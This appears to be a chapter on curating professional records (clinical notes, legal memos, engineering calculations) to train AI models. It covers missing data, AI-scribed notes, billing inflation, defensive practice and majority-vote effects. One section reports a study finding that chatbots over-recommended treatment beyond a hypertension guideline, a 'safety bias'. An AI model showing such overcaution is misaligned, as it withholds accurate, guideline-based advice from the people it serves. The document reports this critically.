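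A better record helps. Suppose that the nurse who first saw the patients wrote "looks unwell" for 150 of the 200 and for nobody else. The model learns to scan all 150. The doctor scanned 50 of the other 850, so the model scans about 6% of them at random and finds perhaps three of those 50. It now scans about 153 of the 200 instead of 40. The improvement comes from a free-text field that a developer might have discarded as untidy.

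Earlier entries can help us infer what a missing one would have contained. If a doctor ordered hourly checks at noon, the doctor was probably worried then. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) built a method on this idea in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. The method separates unrecorded factors that the expert knew about from random disturbances that the expert did not. In their airline pricing example, the staff who set profit margins know about seasons and events, but not about the swings in operating costs that also affect the final price.

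A model should try to infer the expert's knowledge from the history without copying the disturbances, but the recent history contains traces of both. Shao and colleagues assume that a disturbance is added to the expert's intended action and dies away after a known number of steps. History from more than that many steps back is then free of the current disturbance, so their method uses it to work out what the expert intended. The method did better than earlier ones in a pricing simulation and on simulated robots.

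Medical notes fit these assumptions less well, because a prescription is not a number with some noise added, and a disturbance such as a wrong diagnosis can persist for years. The noon order also contains a clue only because a worried doctor gave it. Once a model gives the orders, it can't infer how the patient looks from its own earlier decisions and can learn only from the patient's progress. If the missing fact matters, it is usually better to start recording it or to have the model ask for it.

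### Work that never reaches the archive

Some records are missing altogether, and seldom at random. When both sides in a legal dispute expect the same result, they usually settle, often on confidential terms, so no court writes a judgment. Published judgments therefore include a disproportionate number of close cases. A model trained on them may overestimate how many disputes could go either way, and its training data will include few of the hopeless claims that lawyers talk clients out of bringing.

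A lawyer's conversation with a client is usually privileged, meaning that a court cannot force either of them to reveal it. The client can waive the protection but has little reason to do so for a software company. Outside developers can therefore get contracts and briefs far more easily than advice about whether to sign or sue. A law firm already has this advice in its own files, but it still owes each client confidentiality, and a model trained on those files and used by many clients could reveal one client's advice to another.

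Engineering records tend to leave out abandoned designs. An engineer who finds that a beam would be loaded to 120% of its capacity picks a bigger beam and files the calculation for that one, so practically every calculation in the archive ends in a pass. A model trained to complete these calculations gets thousands of examples ending in "OK" and hardly any ending in "fails", which prepares it poorly for checking somebody else's beam. Software archives have less of this problem because they include rejected versions.

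Medical archives are missing patients who refused to share their records, and the audits described above are missing people for the same reason. Weiner and colleagues recorded a visit only if both patient and clinician agreed. In Treloar and colleagues' study, six patients declined and 78 took part. In Berdahl and colleagues' study, three of the 12 physicians observed withdrew their data, citing privacy, after learning the study's real purpose.

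We can put limits on how much the three physicians who withdrew might have changed the result if we assume they each wrote about as many entries as the others. The confirmed share of entries about symptoms for all 12 physicians would be about 29%, instead of 38.5%, if none of those three's entries could be confirmed, and about 54% if all of them could. The lower end seems more likely, since a physician with accurate notes had less to worry about, but privacy is also a good reason to withdraw.

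Audits miss certain patients too. Berdahl and colleagues left out the most and least urgent cases, and Treloar and colleagues needed patients who understood English well and were fit to consent. Nobody should assume that notes about an unconscious patient, or one who needs an interpreter, are as accurate as the notes in these samples. (Missing outcomes, which are known only where the expert took a particular decision, raise a different problem called selective labels.)

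### Notes that AI helped to write

A developer can no longer safely assume that a person composed a clinical note with only some help from templates. An AI scribe may have listened to the visit and drafted the note, which the doctor then edited and signed. *Beyond human ears* (2025) mentions one American health system where more than 7,000 physicians used such tools in 2.5 million visits over 14 months. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that 28% of clinicians in a 2026 survey used AI to help with notes or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024.

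In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at the University of California, Davis, grade 356 AI drafts of notes on their own visits from 2024. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, at least one error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft wrongly listed diabetes for a patient, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

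Doctors are supposed to catch such errors before they sign. In a set of 960 notes from the same trial, they changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes as the software wrote them. An untouched draft may have been good, and the researchers did not check how many errors remained in the signed notes. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, and the drafts are unlikely to have differed that much in quality.

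AI-drafted notes may be no worse than notes doctors write alone. In the 2026 trial *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes on the same visits. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the accuracy gap could easily be due to chance. AI's effect on note length is also unclear. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a review of the research, cites one study in which notes became shorter with AI and another in which physicians added more text of their own than they did with human scribes.

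Software makes different kinds of error from tired humans, so a filter designed to catch human errors will not check for them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) gives examples from a clinic whose notes are in Dutch. The software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* (plant care), and it put advice to continue chemotherapy into a cardiologist's note after the patient had described an earlier cancer.

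Billing has changed too, though estimates of the change differ. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. Those who adopted an AI scribe went on to bill an extra 1.81 relative value units a week compared with colleagues who had not. American insurers price medical services in these units, and the increase is worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so some of the increase comes from extra work. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) gives a much larger figure of $1,004 a month per clinician at one group of hospitals, taken from an evaluation of a single vendor's product.

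Insurers argue that hospitals are now recording illness that makes no difference to treatment. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers for anaemia after childbirth. In hospitals where the diagnosis was growing fastest, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis rose from 4.0% in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. One insurer had an obstetrician review charts at a hospital system with especially fast growth, and fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* that a later Blue Cross Blue Shield study put the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942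 million through 2025.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) instead attributes the rise to older and sicker patients, changes in coding guidelines and more accurate coding. Both sides have money at stake. The fast-growing hospitals started well below the rest, so part of their increase could be catching up. The claims also do not show which hospitals used AI. But the fast-growing hospitals went on to exceed the others by about half, and ageing can't explain why the rate of anaemia among new mothers tripled in three years. The chart review is the best evidence that many of the added diagnoses were wrong, although it covers only one hospital system, which the insurer picked because it stood out.

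A developer can see the problem without settling this argument. At those hospitals, "anaemia after childbirth" evidently changed meaning between 2022 and 2025. A model trained on the later records would give the diagnosis three times as often as one trained on the earlier records. If each record is dated, a developer can see the jump and investigate it, rather than unknowingly averaging the two meanings into one that nobody used in practice.

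If a doctor signs an AI-drafted note without reading it, a model trained on that note learns the drafting model's habits as if they were the doctor's. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, recommend disclosing which content AI drafted and comparing the audio with the signed note in random audits. Hospitals that want to do this should check their software settings soon, because some tools do not keep the recording or the transcript, as GAO points out. Without them, nobody can check the note against the visit.

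### An audit procedure

Auditors should sample records at random within groups defined by author, site, type of case and period. A new period should start whenever an AI tool or a new billing rule came in, as when Medicare changed its documentation rules for office visits in 2021. A hundred records per group give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider if a few people wrote most of the records, so five records from each of 20 doctors are better than 50 from each of two.

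**The audit should compare the records with the work.** Unless recordings of past work survive, the auditor has to follow current work and assume that older records from the same people are similar. In medicine, two hundred visits of 6.6 minutes, the median that Berdahl and colleagues observed, come to roughly 22 hours of audio. In law, the auditor can read a memo against the emails and call notes behind it and interview the associate who wrote it. In engineering, someone can redo the calculation and visit the site. For each field, the auditor should count how many entries the evidence confirms, contradicts or cannot settle, and how many events are missing from the record. Ordinary records are probably somewhat worse than the results suggest, because people write them unobserved.

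**Unrecorded inputs.** Soon after a decision, an auditor can ask the expert what they knew that isn't in the file and what would have changed their decision. The auditor then checks whether each piece of information affects the result and whether any recorded field could substitute for it, as the nurse's note did. If it affects the result and has no substitute, the decision is unsafe to copy.

A developer can mark each field that is unfit for the model to read, unfit for it to learn to write, or both. To stop a model learning to write a field, the developer leaves that field's tokens out of the training loss. For a hospital with the faults described here, the marking might look like this.

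| Field | Let the model read it? | Train the model to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of the part of the body the patient complained about | Yes | Yes, from findings supplied to the model |
| Autofilled symptom reviews and unrelated examinations | No | No |
| Blood pressure and laboratory results | Yes | No, they come from instruments |
| Decisions that depended on hidden information | Only as history | No, train the model to ask for the missing fact |
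| Diagnoses added for billing | Only after a chart review | No |
| AI-drafted text that nobody edited | Only after a check against the recording | No |

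## Telling professional norms from defensive practice

An audit can confirm that a doctor ordered a scan and that the patient had it, but not that the patient needed it or that the doctor ordered it for the patient's sake.

### Rules, custom and self-protection

Professionals may do something because a written rule requires it, because their colleagues usually do it, or because it will protect them if someone complains. Written rules and customs are both professional norms, while acting to protect oneself is defensive practice. The examples in the table are invented.

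| Field | Written rule | Custom | Self-protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Asking about blood thinners after a head injury, as a guideline requires | Seeing every patient again after six weeks | Scanning a patient who has almost no chance of a bleed |
| Law | Keeping a brief within the court's page limit | Putting definitions at the front of a contract | Sending a client to a specialist with a question the lawyer can answer |
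| Engineering | Applying the load factors in the building code | Using only a few beam sizes on each floor | Choosing a bigger beam in case somebody questions the design |

An expert can have several reasons for a single action in a record. Doctors tell patients with head injuries to come back if the headache gets worse because guidelines recommend it, because their colleagues do it, and because it would help them in court. The advice is also good for the patient. So evidence that an expert acted partly for legal protection doesn't show that the action was useless.

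Written rules are the easiest to identify, since a developer can look up the text that applied on the date of the record. To identify customary practice, a developer has to count how often professionals act a certain way, and an archive is better for this than most courtroom testimony. Peters (2024) writes in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that expert witnesses often don't know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. A developer can calculate that share from an archive of 100,000 notes, though only for the hospital that kept it.

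### Whether custom sets the standard of care

American courts have disagreed for about a century over whether following custom is enough to make a doctor competent. If it is, a model that copied the most common practice would be competent by definition.

The best-known ruling against deferring to custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two coal barges towed by two tugs sank in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts of strengthening wind, and four other tows had taken shelter, but the masters' own radios on these two tugs did not work. Most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that courts must ultimately decide what is required. Hand also found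 that there was no settled custom about radios, so his remarks on custom went further than the case required.

For most of the twentieth century, legal scholars believed that the law made an exception for doctors and judged them by customary practice. The usual reasons were that juries cannot judge medicine and that doctors put patients first. In its strongest form, the rule protects customary care even if nobody has shown that the care works. Peters, who advised the drafters of the recent reform and supports it, doubts that doctors' practices are so selfless. He cites evidence that doctors who own an X-ray facility or laboratory order its services far more often than doctors who don't. By his count, nearly half of American states have already dropped the custom rule.

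In 2024 the American Law Institute, an independent body that publishes summaries of the law called restatements, approved one on medical malpractice. It defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A new standard of care for medical liability*, 2025). The test is therefore what doctors consider competent, which may be better than what most of them do. Early drafts presumed that customary practice set the standard. The drafters removed this presumption after patients' lawyers objected, but the official comments still describe prevailing practices as usually competent.

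Restatements do not bind courts (Sharma, McKenna and Brenner, 2025, *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*). Many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now, according to the abstract in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). An earlier restatement still defines lawyers' ordinary duty by normal professional practice and says this is generally true of all professions. It is less clear whether this rule covers engineers, because an Arizona decision that Peters also cites denied car engineers the right to set their own standard.

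Peters quotes a warning from the physician David Eddy that is especially relevant to training on records. Eddy argued that measuring what practitioners do, and making that the standard of care, would carry a high risk of enshrining inappropriate practice. Supervised fine-tuning does much the same thing, since it makes the model's choices match the measured frequencies. (The next section deals with errors that a whole profession shares.)

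A custom-based standard can also turn defensive practice into custom. If most surgeons begin to order magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for back pain because they fear missing something, a surgeon who relies on a careful examination departs from custom and faces more legal risk than before. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, describes such a change and suggests that imaging is becoming a standard part of the first assessment. A developer who filtered out uncommon tests as suspicious would keep these scans because they are now common.

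### Why behaviour alone cannot separate them

Suppose that an expert always chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

V(a) + kL(a)

where V is the act's value to the client, L is the protection from blame it gives the expert, and k is the weight the expert puts on that protection. Doing nothing scores 0. A doctor considers three tests for three different patients.

| Test | Value to patient (V) | Weighted protection (kL) | Total | Total if nobody could blame the doctor |
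|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly harmful but protective | −2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Useful, no protection | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Useful and protective | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The doctor orders all three tests, so the records show the same choice for each. A developer can infer from the orders that each total was above zero, but not how much of it was value to the patient. The developer could assume any values of V, even that every test in the archive harmed the patient, and then pick values of kL that make up the difference. The predicted orders would still match the archive exactly. More records of the same kind would only improve the estimate of the totals.

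Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. In the doctor's case, R could be value to the patient, and p could include the pull of self-protection.

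Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. For example, a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy fits every reward. Even perfect knowledge of a doctor's behaviour therefore rules out no account of what the doctor wants. A model that pursues the wrong reward could also do great damage, because whatever policy it follows, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible.

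Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward, and they show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest.

- The doctor wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The doctor wants to perform exactly the acts in the records, for their own sake, and does so perfectly.
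- The doctor wants to avoid exactly those acts and gets it wrong every time.

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a program that already describes the behaviour. We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from one in which the doctor wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way.

The result has limits. The simplicity argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational. Most importantly, the theorem applies only when we assume nothing about how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These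 can't come from the observations alone. Interviewing the doctor, for example, helps only if we assume that the doctor knows the real reasons and is reasonably honest about them.

We can assume that a test's value to the patient, V, does not depend on whether the patient can sue. If we can find similar patients with and without that right, V stays the same while the protection changes, and the harmful test is the only one in the table that the doctor stops ordering. The protection has to fall far enough for this to happen. Halving it from 5 to 2.5 leaves the harmful test with a total of 0.5, so the doctor still orders it.

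### What doctors do when patients cannot sue

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, made such a comparison using a rule that bars active-duty US military personnel from suing over negligent treatment in military hospitals. Family members of personnel can sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and anyone treated in a civilian hospital can sue.

Comparing only service members across military and civilian hospitals would mix the effect of immunity with every other difference between the hospitals. Frakes and Gruber therefore estimated those other differences from patients who could sue in either kind of hospital. The following costs per patient are invented to show the calculation.

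| Patients | Military hospital | Civilian hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty personnel | $9,500 (cannot sue) | $10,500 (can sue) | $1,000 |
| Family members and retirees | $10,500 (can sue) | $11,000 (can sue) | $500 |

Military hospitals are $500 cheaper even for people who can sue, so without immunity we would expect treating active-duty patients there to cost $10,000. It costs $9,500, so we attribute the other $500, or 5%, to immunity. This estimate is valid only if the cost difference between hospitals would otherwise be the same for both groups. Frakes and Gruber also used closures of military hospitals, which moved many service members to places where they could sue.

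Both approaches showed a reduction of about 5% in inpatient care, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), NBER's summary of the working paper. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%. The data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that immunity from lawsuits worsened patient outcomes, including deaths and readmissions. The trade publication RevCycleIntelligence reported that the effect was larger in states without caps on non-economic damages. We would expect this if fear of lawsuits was the cause.

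I would be wrong to treat the 5% as exact, and Frakes and Gruber themselves call the evidence suggestive.

Deaths and readmissions are crude measures that would not show that a diagnosis came a month late. Military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried, so they have less to gain from extra tests, and service members are healthier than most patients. The same doctors also treat family members who can sue. Habits formed with one group probably carry over to the other, which would make the measured effect too small.

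The main limitation for a developer is that these figures are totals. If testing falls by 22% when patients can't sue, roughly one test in five depended on liability, but a developer can't tell from the figure which tests those were. Deleting a random fifth of the tests from an archive would mostly remove tests that doctors would have ordered anyway.

### Why surveys give higher numbers

Defensive practice looks much more common when studies count the doctors who report it than when they count orders. Ghozlan, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, found that 84.4% of 211 physicians reported it. A meta-analysis of studies from around the world put the figure at 75.8%, according to Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive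 Medicine Practices*. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a study that counted orders and found lower figures.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Physicians in Jordan who reported defensive acts | 84.4% |
| American neurosurgeons who ordered imaging solely for defence | 72% |
| Physicians' orders judged at least partly defensive | 28% |
| Share of costs judged at least partly defensive | 13% |
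| Fall in diagnostic testing when patients could not sue | 22% |
| Fall in inpatient spending when patients could not sue | 5% |

Most of the gap comes from counting different things. Suppose 100 doctors order 100 tests each, and 84 of them each order five of those tests purely to protect themselves. Then 84% of the doctors practise defensively, but only 420 of the 10,000 tests, or 4.2%, are defensive. The Jordanian answers fit this picture, with an average score for defensive acts of only 2.1 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always").

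Surveys of defensive practice also count acts that benefit patients. Yılmaz Başer and colleagues, who surveyed 128 emergency specialists in Türkiye, included spending more time with patients and taking more care over informed consent in their score for defensive behaviour. A doctor may well do these things out of fear, but a model should still learn them. They resemble the test described above that both helps the patient and protects the doctor, which doctors would order even if nobody could sue.

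Both surveys relied on volunteers and on doctors' own judgment of their motives, without checking any charts. Some doctors may exaggerate because they want the law to change. Others may not notice that they are practicing defensively. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* describes defensive practices so ingrained that they have become "unconscious". Doctors who are immune from lawsuits can still face other kinds of blame, so the military figures measure the effect of lawsuits but not the full effect of blame. In the Turkish survey, 43.9% of the doctors worried about their reputation with family and colleagues.

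Ghozlan and colleagues found that doctors who had been through a lawsuit had higher defensive scores, but they found no independent link between those scores and a specialty's lawsuit risk. The sample was small and mostly under 31, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers trying to identify defensive records may learn more from which doctor wrote a record than from the doctor's specialty.

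Defensive practice also includes avoiding risky patients and procedures. These decisions leave few traces in the records, because a patient the surgeon turned away does not appear in that surgeon's operating notes. Deleting unnecessary tests from the records will not correct for this avoidance.

### Protective drafting and oversized beams

Legal records need a different reading, because protecting the client from blame is often the lawyer's job. A clause that limits a seller's liability may be what the seller is paying for, so it counts towards V. Defensive practice in law means protecting the lawyer. For example, a memo might call a contract "likely, though not certain, to be enforceable" when its author has no real doubt, or list a dozen remote risks so that nobody can complain that one was left out.

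Hedges like these are hard to judge from the memo alone, but other documents can help. If the lawyer told a colleague by email that the contract was plainly enforceable, the hedge in the memo looks defensive. But the lawyer may have written the email carelessly and thought harder about the memo.

Changes in the law could allow a comparison like the one in military hospitals. English barristers were immune from negligence claims over their work in court until the House of Lords abolished the immunity in 2000. Australia's High Court kept a similar immunity in 2005. Researchers could compare barristers' written advice on similar cases before and after the English change. But the immunity covered only work closely connected with court proceedings, so researchers would learn little about contracts this way.

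In engineering, the margin can at least be measured. *Utilization of Structural Steel in Buildings* (Moynihan and Allwood, 2014) examined more than 10,000 beams in 23 steel-framed buildings and found that, on average, the load was less than half of what the beam could carry. Moynihan and Allwood attribute most of the spare capacity to rationalisation rather than to caution by engineers, who do not pay for the steel but would have to answer for a sagging floor. Rationalisation means using extra material to save labour. If a floor has beams of only three sizes, for example, builders can order and fit them more easily, but many of the beams will be bigger than they need to be.

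A model trained on these designs would learn to choose oversized beams, and a developer who labelled them all defensive would mislabel most of them. Whether the habit is worth keeping depends on the prices of steel and labour and on how much the client cares about the emissions from making steel. Calculation sheets seldom include this information.

### When caution is justified

Some margins exist because nobody knows exactly what will happen. In the tug case, Hand used the phrase "coefficient of prudence" to mean that a tug's master should not expose the barges to every storm they could probably survive. An engineer may give a beam 30% spare capacity because they expect the tenant to install heavier equipment later, and a lawyer may hedge because two courts have disagreed.

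When a danger is rare, justified caution can look wasteful. Suppose that missing a bleed in the brain does 1,000 units of harm, a scan does 2 units of harm through radiation and false alarms, and a patient has a 1 in 300 chance of a bleed that the scan would catch. The scan prevents 3.3 units of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But 299 of every 300 scans will come back normal, and a reviewer who sees only the results might call nearly all of them defensive. For a patient with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the scan prevents only 1 unit of harm and is not worth doing, though this patient's notes may differ from the first patient's by a single word.

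Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, distinguish defensive medicine from careful practice, in which a doctor orders extra tests to understand a complicated case. The distinction is sound but depends on the doctor's purpose, which the record often omits. Liability can also make doctors more careful in ways that help patients, which is one reason for having it. The military study found no measured harm from removing liability in one healthy population, but that result may not hold elsewhere.

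### Caution in language models

Some evidence suggests that language models also recommend too much treatment. In *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models*, Polus, Boczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 40 questions about a European guideline on high blood pressure in January 2026. A physician marked 97 of the 120 answers correct. Among the rest, Polus and colleagues saw a tendency to recommend immediate drugs or hospital admission where the guideline recommended them less strongly, which they call a "safety bias".

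The evidence for the bias is thin because it rests on three example questions, and the researchers do not report how many errors went the other way. In one example, about a woman with diabetes, ChatGPT did recommend lifestyle changes before drugs, as the guideline does. In another, all three models recommended immediately admitting a pregnant woman with very high blood pressure. The guideline only advises doctors to consider admission, but many doctors would probably forgive that error.

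Polus and colleagues suggest that safety training causes the bias, but they did not test this. Models could also have learned it from the defensive habits of the professionals whose writing they trained on, or they could have recalled the guideline incorrectly. A developer can narrow down the cause by testing a model on the same cases after each stage of training. If the model recommends needless scans more often after fine-tuning on hospital records, the records are the likely source. If the increase appears only after safety training, the records are probably not the source.

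Another check is to change the doctor's liability while keeping the clinical details the same, for instance by adding that the patient is a service member who cannot sue. A model that then orders fewer scans has learned to associate scans with liability. If the number stays the same, the model may still have copied defensive scans without learning that association.

AI tools may also add a new kind of defensive practice to future records. Wei and colleagues consider a doctor who receives a diagnosis from software that gives no reasons. The manufacturer may share the blame if the doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, but the doctor bears all of it for rejecting a correct one. If sole blame is a loss of 10 to the doctor and shared blame a loss of 4, then with software that is right half the time, the average loss is 2 for agreeing and 5 for disagreeing. With these values, agreeing is safer for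 the doctor whenever the software is right more than about 29% of the time.

These payoffs are hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out the doctor's concern for the patient. But if doctors do behave this way, their agreement with the software is poor evidence that it was right. A developer who trains a new model on those decisions would treat the old model's errors as expert judgment.

### Labelling suspected defensive content

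A developer can use the following procedure on a sample of records, starting with the most common or most costly types of act.

1. Look for a written rule that required the act on that date, and check that it applied to this case.

2. Compare how often experts did the same thing for similar clients when their liability was different. Useful comparisons include the years before and after a change in the law, or neighbouring states with different rules. Check that nothing else important changed at the same time, such as a guideline or the price of a test.

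3. Have two experts from outside the organisation review each act separately, with the full file. Ask whether a well-informed client would have wanted it, and whether the expert would have done it if nobody could ever assign blame. Keep the two answers apart and allow "cannot tell". In engineering, also ask the designer what ratio of load to capacity they were aiming for and why.

4. Check the reviewers' totals against the comparison in step 2. If they say that doctors would have skipped 40% of tests without liability, but testing falls by only 22% where patients can't sue, they are probably labelling too much as defensive.

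The developer then has to decide what to do with each type of act.

| Finding | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A valid rule requires it, or it helps the client | Keep, whatever the motive | Advice on when to return after a head injury |
| Reviewers disagree, or its value depends on facts missing from the file | Mark as uncertain | A scan for a patient who may have seemed confused |
| Strong evidence that it does not help the client | Remove from what the model learns to write | A hedge that contradicts the lawyer's own research |

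The strength of evidence needed to treat a practice as defensive depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a needless scan does 2 units of harm and a needed one does 30 units of good, removing a type of scan makes sense only when at least 94% of those scans are needless. For a seemingly superfluous sentence in a memo, a much lower percentage would be enough.

Developers should keep an act in the file even when they remove it from the training target. Suppose a doctor orders a needless scan, sees that it is normal and sends the patient home. If the developer deletes the scan and its result, the record will falsely show that the doctor discharged the patient without a scan. It is better to leave both in the model's input and exclude only the order from the training loss. Later decisions that relied on the result may need a mark too.

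Marking also helps the professionals who will use the model. A doctor in a state where custom still sets the standard of care takes a legal risk by skipping a customary scan, even if the scan is useless. A developer can use the marks to train the model to report that the scan is unlikely to help this patient but that most local doctors would order it. The doctor and patient can then consider both facts when deciding whether to do the scan.

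## Finding local errors and errors the whole profession shares

Experts also make mistakes unrelated to self-protection. Training removes some of these from a model's answers and makes others more common, depending mainly on whether experts share them.

### How a model can do better than its teachers

After fine-tuning, the probability a model assigns to an answer is roughly the share of experts who gave it. A setting called temperature determines how the model uses these probabilities to choose an answer. At a temperature of 1, it picks each answer in proportion to its probability. Close to 0, it nearly always picks the most likely one, which works like a majority vote among the experts.

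Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Transcendence* when such a vote beats every expert who took part. If each expert is equally likely to have written any given record, a perfectly trained model at temperature 1 gets the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert. At a low temperature it can, if the most common answers score better overall than the best expert's answers.

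"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" tested its claim with chess, where ratings measure skill. Its small models learned to predict the next move from games on the website Lichess between players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions in each game, probably those where weak players are likely to blunder but make different blunders.

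A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer random errors for a vote to cancel. They found less variety in stronger players' moves, but could measure it only in positions that many games share, such as openings.

The size of the gain depends on how independent the errors are. Suppose 11 doctors each hold the wrong view on 30% of yes-or-no questions, and one doctor's errors tell us nothing about another's. The majority is wrong only when at least six doctors are wrong about the same question:

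P(majority wrong) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.08

The majority of the 11 doctors is wrong on about 8% of questions, and with 25 such doctors it would be wrong on less than 2%. More records from the same 11 doctors would not help, because each doctor would repeat the same views.

Now suppose all 11 doctors learned from one textbook that is wrong on 20% of the questions, and each doctor independently gets 12.5% of the rest wrong. Each is still wrong 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but the majority is now wrong on about 20% of questions, because the vote removes almost all of the doctors' independent errors but none of the errors they learned from the textbook.

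If most experts share a bad habit, sampling a model's answers at a low temperature makes the habit more common in them. The table shows the share of answers that would contain the habit, assuming the decision is a single choice between two options.

| Temperature | Habit in 30% of records | Habit in 60% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 88% |
| 0.1 | Under 0.1% | 98% |

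Developers often lower the sampling temperature to get consistent answers, so a needless antibiotic prescribed in 60% of the records can appear in nearly all of the model's answers.

The vote also treats different wordings of the same decision as separate answers, so the wrong answer can win even when most experts are right. If 60% of doctors withhold the antibiotic but express this in three equally common ways, each version gets 20% of the vote. The other 40% win if they all write the same prescription. A developer can prevent this by converting decisions to a standard form before training.

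### Shared misconceptions and specialists

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work to experts with different knowledge. They invented facts and simulated experts who each knew some of them and were wrong about the rest. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and erred independently, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. But Abreu and colleagues warn that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions.

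A model can still do well if the people who understand a subject write most of the records about it, which Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. For two experts, *a* and *b*, and a model at temperature 1, beating both requires that

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

Here r is the quality of an expert's answer to a question, g is the share of the records on that question that the expert wrote, and E is the average over all questions. Experts who write more about a question must tend to answer it better.

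The most common answer in a professional archive can easily be wrong. Suppose family doctors write 90 of every 100 notes about a rare disease and choose the right treatment 20% of the time, while specialists write the other 10 and are right 90% of the time. Only 27 of the 100 notes contain the right treatment. If the other 73 agree on one wrong treatment, a model trained on the notes will nearly always choose it at low temperature. But if each note includes the author's specialty, the model can learn that specialists treat the disease differently, and a developer can ask for the specialist's answer.

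Models can also combine facts when no single expert knows all of them. In Abreu and colleagues' hardest test, a model had to link two facts from different experts. It succeeded 34% of the time, and over 60% of the time when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing rule succeeded 20% of the time. Combining facts adds knowledge but does not correct a fact that everyone has wrong.

Tests of language models show that a majority vote can fail when voters make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models may share more errors than lawyers do because they learn from much of the same text, but lawyers also share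 textbooks and templates.

### Treatment that depends on the hospital

*Hospital variation in the treatment of cT1a renal cancer*, by Bresser, van der Nat and colleagues, found substantial differences in how hospitals managed small kidney cancers. Patients' other illnesses and the complexity of their tumours did not fully explain the variation, and treatment depended partly on which hospital made the diagnosis. Unless the treatments are equally good, some patients are getting a worse one because of the hospital they went to, but we cannot tell which patients from the variation alone.

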